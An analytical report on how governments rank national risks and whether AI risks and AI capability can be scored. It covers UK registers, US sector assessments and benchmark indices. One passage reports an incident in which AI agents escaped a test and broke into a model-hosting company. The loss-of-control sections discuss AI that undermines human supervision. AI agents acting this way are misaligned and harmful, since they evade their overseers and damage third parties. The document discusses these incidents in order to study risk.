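Cox also argues that officials cannot use categories to divide money efficiently, and that severity ratings for uncertain consequences are subjective, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. An official could correct a reversal like the one above by multiplying the original figures instead of using the bands, but that would not settle a disagreement about how bad the consequences might be. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which supports Cox's view, notes that people favour matrices most when they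 have little or no data. In those cases, the official would have to guess the figures needed to correct the matrix.

### Expert judgement and its accuracy

There is no long record of national power failures or nuclear accidents from which to calculate their frequency, so governments rely heavily on expert elicitation, the organised collection of specialists' judgements.

For its health assessment, the UK Health Security Agency first consulted experts individually or in small teams. Its analysts drafted scenarios and scores from their judgements, past outbreaks and models, then held review phases in which experts could compare risks and challenge their assessments. In the Cabinet Office's similar process, departments submit their assessments, then specialists from industry, charities, universities and government look for gaps, uncertainties and inconsistent scoring. Public Safety Canada consults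 more widely. Its *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes assessment sessions with provinces, municipalities, Indigenous organisations, businesses and voluntary groups.

Consulting experts separately, rather than in an open meeting, prevents a confident speaker from swaying the others before they have given their opinions. But someone still has to combine the answers, and two reasonable methods can give different scores. If three experts put the chance of an event at 2%, 4% and 20%, the median is 4%, which corresponds to a likelihood score of 3, while the average is nearly 9%, which corresponds to a score of 4.

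Ordinary words are too coarse for some distinctions officials need. In the intelligence profession's standard vocabulary, "remote chance" covers anything up to 5%, which includes three of the register's five likelihood bands. To choose between scores of 1 and 3, an expert has to judge whether an event's probability is closer to one in a thousand or one in thirty, often with few or no past cases as evidence.

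The British government publishes the final scores, with a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside factors. Each risk has its own small chart, where lines from the plotted point show the uncertainty. The main matrix, where readers compare risks, does not show these lines. As with the German ratings, readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

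The accuracy of these judgements is largely unknown. The government does not appear to have published a systematic comparison of its past scores with later events, and such a comparison would take a long time to become informative. The 2026 matrix has about 20 entries in the 5–25% band. If the scores are right and the risks are independent, between one and five of those scenarios should occur over five years, ignoring the shorter period used for malicious risks. But if the true chances are all near 5%, there is a better than one in three chance that none will occur, so five years without one would be weak evidence about whether the scores are accurate.

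COVID-19 is the best-known test of a single risk judgement. A member opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023) recalled that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks but expected it to be influenza. Officials had said that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths. The member put the toll at some 211,000 by the time of the debate. The government had ranked the general risk correctly but was badly wrong about the specific scenario. One case cannot establish how accurate the other scores are, but it does show that a government can rank a broad category of risk highly and still prepare poorly for the form the danger takes.

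### Ranges instead of a single worst case

A government can include uncertainty in the estimate itself by giving a range. For an American national assessment from the 2010s, analysts assumed that a pandemic would make a quarter of the country's 307 million people ill and that between 0.1% and 0.3% of those would die. Their low, best and high estimates were about 77,000, 154,000 and 230,000 deaths.

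The British worst case suits emergency planning, but a minister comparing the expected harm from two risks needs something closer to the American best estimate, because a worst case doesn't show how often milder versions occur. The range also shows when a ranking is uncertain. If another disaster had a best estimate of 120,000 deaths and a range of 60,000 to 250,000, the two ranges would overlap so much that ranking one disaster above the other would mean little. On the British scale both would score 5, since every figure in both ranges is far above 1,000.

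Ranges can still give a false sense of precision. The American analysts considered attack rates of 20%, 25% and 35% when they estimated how many people would fall ill, but used only the 25% rate when they estimated deaths. Combining their own lowest attack and fatality rates, and then their highest, would widen the range of estimated deaths to between 61,000 and 322,000, roughly a fivefold spread instead of a threefold one. Readers can at least find such choices when ranges are published, but a single confidence rating may hide them altogether.

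### What the reviews criticised and what changed

Two reviews examined the British method after COVID-19 exposed its weaknesses. In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the methodology of the 2019 assessment. The Academy made 13 recommendations and later welcomed the progress since then when it commented on the government's response to the COVID inquiry. A House of Lords select committee heard from 85 expert witnesses and published its findings in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

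The committee called the government's approach "centralised and opaque", a criticism that the risk managers' association Airmic repeated in its 2022 paper on national resilience. In the summary published on PreventionWeb as *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee urged the government to stop trying to forecast and mitigate separate risks and instead build general resilience, meaning the ability to cope with many kinds of emergency, including unforeseen ones. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, had told the committee that the country was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate and for those with a low probability but a very high impact.

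UK ministers accepted much of the criticism in principle, agreeing with "the spirit" of the committee's report in their *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023), the Academy's findings informed the changes the government made to its assessment and public register that year.

Several changes address the choice of scenario and the age of the evidence. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes a register that looked two years ahead; the current one looks five years ahead for non-malicious risks. Before 2023, the government based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness. By 2025, it had added variations for a new coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. It had also moved long-term problems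 such as AI into a separate process. Since the 2025 edition, officials have been able to reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for the next full round.

The government also presented the 2023 register as more transparent than earlier editions, and has since brought in external experts to examine the classified assessments. Readers can now see the main assumptions behind a scenario such as the pandemic, but they still cannot see the individual estimates or recalculate the overall impact score.

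The government has gone only part of the way towards general resilience. It treats the listed risks as a representative sample and uses them to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. That reduces the damage from a wrong score, because a hospital generator is useful whatever caused the power cut. But departments still score discrete scenarios and place them on a matrix, a practice the committee wanted the government to move away from. A new Lords committee on national resilience is looking at how risks interact across sectors, countries and periods of time, and is due to report by 30 November 2026 (Hazards Forum, 2026).

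## Whether AI risks can be ranked

The British government leaves AI off its risk matrix and describes it alongside other chronic risks in a separate document, without scores. A US presidential order required federal agencies to assess AI risks to power, water and other essential services every year, but it lasted less than 15 months. Neither government appears to have published a ranking of AI risks. Their reasons differ, and some obstacles would be easier to remove than others.

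### AI outside the British matrix

The Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025 groups 26 risks under seven themes. The UK Government did not score them because it considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for long-lasting risks that affect whole systems. It is possible to estimate the chance of a flood within five years, but asking for the chance that AI will "happen" by 2031 makes little sense because AI is already changing fraud, hiring and cyber crime.

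Instead of scoring the risks, officials reviewed the research on each one, held workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks were likely to affect one another. They also suggest that organisations pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios that combine them. This can expose weaknesses in their plans, but a minister can't use it to decide which of the 26 risks should get money first. One of the 26, end-to-end encryption, has no chapter because the government is still reviewing its analysis.

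The AI chapter concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It does not name loss of control, where AI systems operate outside human oversight and people cannot easily restore it. It also does not compare the size of the harms it describes.

AI still affects the scored register indirectly. At each update, the UK Government requires each risk owner to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the acute event and make it worse. For cyber attacks, it notes that AI can automate the work, speed up attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. If a risk owner decided that this raised the chance of an attack from 4% to 6%, the likelihood score would go from 3 to 4. A reader who saw only the new score could not tell how much of it was due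 to AI.

In April 2026, Berry (2026) and three other MPs asked the government to release its analysis of the chronic technology risks, including AI. They complained that the published synopsis gives little idea of the problems and countermeasures officials have identified, or of whether the countermeasures are likely to work. They also objected to treating foreign interference in digital systems as chronic, arguing that dependence on foreign technology may build up over years, but a foreign state cutting off a service would be a specific, acute event. The same distinction applies to AI, since hospitals may come to rely on it gradually and then lose it within hours.

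### The unpublished AI risk register

A second British document, the AI Risk Register, comes closer to a ranking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to keep the register. DSIT (2024) told Parliament that it lists individual risks and outlines the likelihood and impact of each. Officials could therefore rank the risks, but ministers have not said whether they do.

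DSIT promised to publish the register and said in early 2024 that it would begin doing so that spring. The government changed in July. Ministers have since described the register in written answers to Parliament, all titled *Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Clark (2024) said the register helped the government track and reduce AI risks. In December, a peer asked whether the new government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced. Vallance (2024) replied that the register had existed since 2023 and that the Central AI Risk Function maintained it. He did not commit to publishing it, but said ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. Two months later, Vallance (2025) confirmed that officials were still maintaining it.

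The clearest description of what DSIT's AI register contains came in February 2026, when an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) did not commit to that, but said that the AI register already included them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate says that the central function works with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The government does not appear to have published any of the AI register's entries or scores.

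Adding a risk to the register also sets no timetable for acting on it. When asked in 2024 whether DSIT had a deadline for acting on a newly registered risk, Bhatti (2024) answered that the right plan depended on the risk and that responsibility was spread across government. By September 2026, the AI minister was working from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on a letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The government does not appear to have said publicly who keeps the register now.

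Officials have good reason to keep parts of it secret, since a detailed account of how AI could help an attacker might help one. But the secrecy hides the best existing evidence on whether AI risks can be ranked. Officials have been recording likelihoods and impacts since at least early 2024. If they published just the number of entries that changed position each year, readers would know something about how stable such a ranking is.

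### The American sector assessments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and required a new assessment every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, 16 for sectors such as dams, banks and hospitals, and one for the elections subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked them against six steps drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that no assessment had completed all six.

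| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Sources or assumptions in the other two |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks | 0 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure combining likelihood and impact |
| Identify countermeasures | 16 | One assessment had none |
| Match countermeasures to risks | 0 | Ten made no attempt |

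The agencies could say what AI was used for and what might reduce the danger, but not which danger was largest. GAO notes that they had trouble with the last step, matching countermeasures to risks, partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. A water agency that lists ten threats and ten remedies without estimating which threat matters most has no basis for choosing which remedy to buy first.

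The agencies attributed the gaps in their assessments to the 90-day deadline and a lack of data about a technology that kept changing. But most had followed a Department of Homeland Security template that did not ask for likelihood or a level of risk, so the results are weak evidence that likelihood cannot be estimated. The one assessment that included likelihood might have shown how well it can be estimated, but GAO did not name the sectors because the contents were sensitive.

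The Department of Homeland Security issued a better template for the assessments in August 2024. It asked for percentages or rankings in places but still didn't fully cover likelihood, and the department promised further guidance by March 2025. On 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due, President Trump revoked the executive order that required them each year.

A second presidential order, in March 2025, led the department to pause work under the 2024 memorandum that assigned agencies their broader duties for protecting infrastructure. According to GAO, the department did not expect final guidance from the resulting review until June 2026 and, as of February, expected to complete the AI recommendation at the end of March 2027.

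The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes continuing partnerships between government and industry across the 16 sectors, under the cybersecurity agency CISA. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* reports that a June 2026 executive order also directs CISA to lead work on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. This work may produce better defences sooner than another round of assessments would, but choosing defences is different from comparing the risks.

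### The case for ranking

The argument that a government can rank AI risks rests on four premises:

1. Assessors can state AI risks as distinct scenarios.
2. They can estimate how likely each scenario is within a set period.
3. They can compare the scenarios' impacts.
4. The resulting order stays roughly right until the next edition.

If all four premises hold, a government can rank AI risks well enough to set priorities. If one fails, the ranking may look the same, so the failure can be easy to miss. Three cases are different enough to test the premises fairly: an AI-assisted cyberattack, discriminatory decisions by automated systems, and loss of control over AI.

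### Whether the risks can be stated as scenarios

AI has many uses, so "AI risk", like "electricity risk", is not a single scenario. An assessor has to choose a particular event, which is fairly easy for a cyberattack. For instance, criminals could use AI to find a flaw in software that most hospitals share, causing half the country's hospitals to lose their patient records for two weeks. This event has a beginning, an end and a recognisable victim.

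Discriminatory decisions are harder to fit into this form because they can continue unnoticed for years. A recruitment system that rejects slightly more women than men at a thousand companies never produces an emergency. Still, some cases become discrete events when they come to light. Dutch tax officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, with the help of a risk-scoring system that used nationality as a factor, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An assessor could write a scenario in which a benefits agency wrongly stops payments to 50,000 people, most of them from one ethnic minority, before a court intervenes. Such a scenario would not cover discrimination spread across many companies, as in the recruitment example.

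Loss of control is hard to rank because the term covers events of very different severity. The House of Lords Library distinguishes a passive form, in which people stop supervising systems that have become too fast or complicated to follow, from an active form, in which the systems themselves undermine supervision. A 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, commissioned by the British government, recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detecting an incident. Without these, two assessors could give very different scores because one is thinking of a test that gets out of control and the other of the end of humanity.

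Real incidents are making the smaller versions easier to describe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the escape with the AI minister. An assessor could now write a credible scenario in which agents escape a test and disable a hospital supplier for a week.

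As with flooding, the register could include linked scenarios for loss of control, one for a contained incident and one for a catastrophe. The first premise therefore holds for events, though not for slow harms such as those from the biased recruitment software. But COVID-19 showed that the more precisely officials describe a scenario, the more likely they are to prepare for the wrong version of it.

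### Whether anyone can estimate the likelihood

AI's short history makes its risks harder to score. An official can estimate the chance of a river flood from a century of gauge readings, but there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping control. But governments already score other risks without such records, including terrorist attacks. The likelihood bands are also wide, so an official who estimates a 6% chance when the true chance is 20% still gives the right score.

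For AI-enabled attacks, an assessor can start with how often similar attacks have happened and estimate how much AI adds to the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach to biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over five years, these figures come to about 1.5% and 7%, which would raise the likelihood score on the register's scale from 3 to 4. The estimates are opinions that can't be checked soon, but they separate the risk AI adds from the risk that already existed.

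Discriminatory automated decisions are so likely that a likelihood band is little help in assessing the risk. At least one public body will almost certainly make unfair automated decisions in the next five years, which puts the risk in the top band, above 25%, whether there is one serious case or twenty. The number of people affected each year would be far more informative, and public bodies could collect it if they recorded complaints and corrections consistently. They could start with the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which includes a workbook for recording the risks of an AI system and what officials have done about them.

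Estimates for loss of control vary most. The Lords Library reported that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Wording can also change the estimates. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A separate group estimated the chance of the same outcome from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. If a few extra words can double the median answer, a small difference between two such risks in a ranking means very little.

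### From 2100 to the next five years

Long-range forecasts are also a problem, because a national register needs a figure for the next few years. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

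To put these numbers on the British scale, an official would have to convert them to risks per five-year period. The 78 years from 2022 to 2100 contain 15.6 such periods. If the risk is the same in each, it is 0.38% ÷ 15.6, or about 0.024%, on the superforecasters' figure and 3% ÷ 15.6, or about 0.19%, on the experts'. Both fall into the register's lowest band, which ends at 0.2%, though the experts' figure only just does. If the official spread the same 3% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the risk per five-year period would be 0.203% and score 2.

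The assumption of an even spread matters much more than the starting year:

| Share of the total risk in the next five years | Superforecasters | Score | AI experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 1 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 6.4% (even spread) | 0.024% | 1 | 0.19% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.095% | 1 | 0.75% | 2 |
| 60% | 0.23% | 2 | 1.8% | 3 |

The experts' 3% can therefore produce a score of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how the risk is spread over time. An even spread would suit a meteorite strike, which is about as likely in one decade as in another, but not AI, because the chance depends on how capable the systems become, how widely people use them and how well developers can control them. Someone who expects dangerous systems around 2030 and good safeguards soon afterwards would put much of the risk early, while someone who expects progress to stall would put most of it after 2050 or lower the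 total.

Forecasters can avoid assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time by estimating the near term directly. The tournament also asked about 2030 and 2050, and participants put far less than an even share of the AI risk before 2030. But they gave those answers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An official would need new estimates from people who know what current systems can do, and would still have to decide whose median to use. Under an even spread, the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, more than the width of a band in the register.

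So the second premise holds best where AI changes a risk that officials already follow, such as cyberattacks. Officials can also put a number on catastrophic loss of control, but that number depends largely on which experts they choose and the assumed timing.

### Whether the harms can be compared

A common impact scale can miss the unfairness of discriminatory decisions. If the benefits agency in the earlier scenario wrongly withheld an average of £3,000 each from 50,000 people in one group, the £150 million total would be a moderate economic impact on the British scale. A computer fault that took the same sum from claimants at random would get the same economic score. Many people would consider the discrimination worse because the state treated them unfairly as a group, but none of the register's seven dimensions is specifically about equal treatment or legal rights. Officials could count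 some of the harm under human welfare, if they thought to do so.

Assessors could also add a dimension for rights, but then they would have to decide how much it counts. Suppose they give the hospital cyberattack 4 for damage to services and 1 for damage to rights, and give the discriminatory decisions 2 and 5. With equal weights, the discriminatory decisions rank higher, by 7 to 5. If damage to services counts three times as much, the cyberattack ranks higher, by 13 to 11. More evidence about either risk would not settle which weighting is right.

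Surveys of concern leave this weighting to each respondent. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 71% for worsening economic inequality. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that, of more than 1,000 American AI experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 55% about biased decisions and 25% about job losses. Both surveys put false information near the top, which suggests some agreement among experts. But in Pew's parallel survey of American adults, 56% were highly concerned about job losses, more than twice the share among the experts. A ranking based on concern would depend heavily on which group the government asked, and AI experts are less likely than most people to lose their jobs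 to AI.

Extreme outcomes cause a different problem, because human extinction would get the same top score for deaths as the register's pandemic. For a population of 67 million, the even-spread figures give about 16,000 expected British deaths over five years on the superforecasters' estimate and about 130,000 on the experts'. A 5–25% chance of 840,000 deaths from the pandemic gives between 42,000 and 210,000. On the experts' estimate, extinction from AI falls within the pandemic's range, yet its likelihood score would be three levels lower. Multiplying probability by deaths shows that the two risks are comparable, if the inputs can be trusted, but the matrix cannot show this.

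In defence of the third premise, ministers compare such harms anyway. Whenever they fund hospital computer systems instead of checks on benefits decisions, they give one harm priority over the other, usually without saying why. A published scale at least lets others object. Assessors could also rank the risks under several weightings and report which ones stay near the top in all of them. If the cyberattack came first or second every time, its place near the top would not depend on how much anyone values rights.

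### Whether the order lasts

The German risk analysis may stand for eight years. That would be a long time for a ranking of AI risks, because the evidence behind it can change quickly, as the loss-of-control case shows. The Lords Library's briefing for the January 2026 debate reported that experts agreed AI systems were not then capable of undermining human control. Half a year later, the OpenAI agents broke out of their test. OpenAI regained control, so this one incident does not overturn the experts' judgement. But an official who had scored the contained version of the scenario in January would have had good reason to score it again in August.

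A ranking also depends on the period it covers. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the likely severity of 33 global risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. A government using these results would put AI near the bottom of its list if it planned over two years and near the top if it planned over ten.

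The survey's categories explain part of the difference. Respondents rated misinformation and disinformation separately from AI, and it ranked second over two years, while cyber insecurity ranked sixth. AI contributes to both. AI may therefore rank low over two years because respondents had already counted its most immediate harms under other headings.

The survey's results have been steadier from one year to the next. In the 2025 edition, AI ranked 31st over a two-year horizon and sixth over ten years, almost the same as in 2026, although AI systems had improved considerably in between. This steadiness gives only limited support to the case for ranking, because the ranks measure opinions about a very broad category, and those opinions can stay the same while the risk changes.

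A better reply is that an order need not last for years if officials can revise it when the evidence changes, as British officials have been able to do since the 2025 register. Some positions are also more stable than others. The rank of unfair automated decisions depends less on the next generation of models than the rank of loss of control does, because unfair decisions already happen and will continue for as long as agencies use the systems carelessly. The fourth premise fails for a ranking that stays fixed for five or eight years, but it may hold if the government decides in advance which entries it will review early, and on what evidence.

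### Tiers, urgency and AI inside other risks

A government could sort AI risks into a few broad tiers, as Germany does with climate impacts, instead of ranking them all from first to last. This would avoid arguments over whether a risk comes fourth or fifth. Tiers work when they are much wider than the experts' disagreement. A tier for everything below a 1% chance would hold both tournament estimates if the danger were spread evenly over time, but if 60% of it fell in the next five years, the experts' estimate would be 1.8%, too high for that tier. Another option is the British climate assessment's category "further investigation", for risks that assessors don't know enough about. Loss of control could go there at first. But a risk can remain under investigation for years while nobody prepares for it, so the category would need a deadline.

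Before using such tiers, officials could test their reliability by giving the same evidence to two panels that had no contact with each other and counting how many risks both placed in the same tier. If the panels agreed on the cyberattack but not on loss of control, ministers would know which part of the ranking to trust. Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published such a test for AI, although it would cost little compared with the assessments.

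Ranking risks by urgency would shift attention from their size to the time left to act. Suppose assessors think that loss of control could become a serious danger in eight years, and that it would take ten years to train inspectors, agree on international rules and build reliable ways to shut systems down. The work should then start now, even if the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years is below 0.2%. A superforecaster and a worried AI expert might both accept this, even if they disagreed about the total risk, as long as the first steps cost little money. But they would need to agree roughly on the timing. If one expected the danger in eight years and the other in 40, only the first would see a need to start the ten years of preparation now.

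The remaining alternative is to score AI as part of other risks, as British officials already do. The owner of the hospital cyberattack risk already knows the hospitals, has records of past attacks and is responsible for the defences, so it makes sense for them to judge what AI adds. But the method has no natural place for loss of control, which is not just a worse version of an existing risk. It also spreads AI's effects over many entries, so nobody sees the total unless someone adds them up.

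Giving AI its own entry in a risk register can count some harm twice. Suppose a cyberattack would cost £1 billion, and AI raises its chance from 10% to 14%. The expected loss rises from £100 million to £140 million. If a separate AI entry also included the extra £40 million, the two entries would total £180 million, counting AI's contribution twice. Officials can avoid this by asking each risk owner for two estimates, one with AI and one without. The government can then add up the differences to estimate AI's overall contribution and publish the total beside the register, not as another entry in it.

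The risks would not be independent, however. Bhatti told Parliament in 2024 that the central function would look at factors common to many AI risks, such as the capability of the models. One new model could make cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation worse in the same month, and the departments responsible for them might each prepare as though only their own risk had risen. If AI risks were scored inside separate entries, a central team would need to check that all the risk owners were making the same assumptions about AI.

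None of these methods suits all three cases. An AI-enabled cyberattack fits best within the existing cyber entries, where officials have data and someone is responsible for the risk. Loss of control needs its own entry, with separate scenarios for an incident and a catastrophe, and should be ranked by how long preparation would take. For discriminatory decisions, assessors should measure how many people are affected, because a likelihood score is almost no use for something that already happens. A minister would then have a short list of priorities instead of a single ranking. The list would still depend on judgements about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are changing, so assessors would need a way to measure both.

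## Whether AI capability can be measured without a physical unit

German officials report heavy rain in millimetres, measured with a rain gauge that a technician can check by pouring in a known amount of water. Their records are comparable over time because 20 millimetres of rain in 1960 was the same depth of water as 20 millimetres today. A test score for an AI system does not come with a unit, a checkable instrument or a comparable record by default. It applies only to one set of problems, and nobody can check the test by feeding it a known amount of capability.

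AI capability is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from other evidence. Intelligence and inflation are constructs too, and people measure both, but the lack of a physical unit limits what an official can say based on the numbers.

### What the numbers allow an official to say

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they support. Three of his types matter here:

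| Scale | Example | Valid statement | Invalid statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Low, medium and high climate risk | The risk rose from medium to high | It rose by as much as a risk that went from low to medium |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Monday's rise of 10 degrees was twice Tuesday's rise of 5 | 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C |
| Ratio | Millimetres of rain | Twice as much rain fell this month | |

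One way to check a statement is to change the unit and see whether it remains true. In Fahrenheit, 10°C and 20°C become 50°F and 68°F, so 20°C seems "twice as hot" as 10°C only because of where the Celsius scale has its zero. A rise of 10°C is still twice a rise of 5°C, because the two rises become 18 and 9 degrees in Fahrenheit.

A benchmark score measures the number of problems solved on a ratio scale, but it usually measures capability only on an ordinal scale. Suppose the best system solves 100 of 200 programming problems one year, 140 the next and 180 the year after. Each gain is 40 problems, but if the last 40 were much harder than the others, the second gain represents more progress. An official can say that systems improved in both years, but not that they improved by the same amount.

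An ordinal scale, which only ranks systems, is enough for officials to check whether any system has passed a fixed mark on a fixed test. To say that progress has sped up since the last risk analysis, they need at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

Even a good scale is no use if the test measures the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, an official might use a written virology exam to judge whether an AI system could help someone make a dangerous virus. If the questions mostly reward recall of published facts, a high score is little evidence that the system could help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

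Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how researchers deal with this problem. They warn that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and what it is meant to measure can produce poorly supported claims and policies. They also released a checklist for benchmark designers. The review examines research practice, so it doesn't show that any particular benchmark fails. A test can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, but an official would have no way of knowing that.

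Social scientists have long had to measure things that have no physical unit, such as democracy and prejudice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem and that AI researchers should borrow social scientists' methods. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), names four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, the broad idea people have in mind, such as "good at hacking". The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition such as "able to find and exploit an unknown flaw in common software, without human help, for less than £1,000". Researchers need this definition before they build the third, an instrument, which might be 100 programs with hidden flaws. The fourth is the individual measurements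 they collect with it.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test without defining exactly what they are measuring. Non-specialists could help a government write that definition. A hospital's head of security may not know how to build a test but can say whether the £1,000 limit is realistic. The framework doesn't supply a unit, and two groups could still choose different definitions, but readers could see where they differed.

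Researchers can also check a test against other tests. If two tests of hacking rank systems in much the same order, that is evidence of convergent validity. If the hacking tests also rank them in the same order as a mathematics test, they may be measuring general ability, which would count against their discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check matters for a risk report because, if scores on most tests rise and fall together, a single index of capability makes sense, but separate indicators for cyber attacks and biological weapons may give officials the same information twice.

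### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. Google DeepMind, whose own systems are on the scale, paid for the work. The model predicts a system's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

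C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. The curve is S-shaped, flat at the bottom where the benchmark is too hard for a system and at the top where it is too easy.

The method can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose system A scored 80% on an old benchmark and system B scored 30% on a new one. If several other systems took both and did far worse on the new one, the new benchmark must be harder, so B may be more capable than A. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They started with every capability and difficulty at zero, then used a computer to adjust them until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones.

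The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Both the zero and the unit have to be chosen, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One point is then a twentieth of the gap between those two systems, much as a degree Celsius was once a hundredth of the gap between freezing and boiling water.

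As with Celsius, ratios on this scale have no meaning, so GPT-5 cannot be called 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences are meant to be comparable, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. This follows from the shape of the curve, because each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale (about 1.23, with a slope of 0.21). If Ho and colleagues had chosen a different curve, the systems would have stayed in roughly the same order but the distances between them would have changed. The equal spacing is therefore an assumption, though researchers can partly test it by checking how well the model predicts scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the model explained 71% of the variation on average.

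The index does address one problem with raw percentages, which is that the same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. When a system's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on the other. An official who tracked only ARC-AGI would think AI had improved more than twice as much as an official who tracked only the other benchmark.

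Ho and colleagues also assume that one number can describe a system's capability, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying places from images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Such differences are small for most purposes, but they matter for risk. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised system may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A system that was mediocre at everything except virology could worry a health agency and still score low on the index.

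The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions or answers. They think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Small gaps between systems may not reflect a difference in capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93, just below GPT-5, but with a plausible range of 146.57 to 152.57, so either could be ahead.

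A government would probably want to use such an index to detect when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When capability began to rise twice as fast, the method usually detected the acceleration within two or three months. But in simulations with no change of pace, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

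### METR's time horizon

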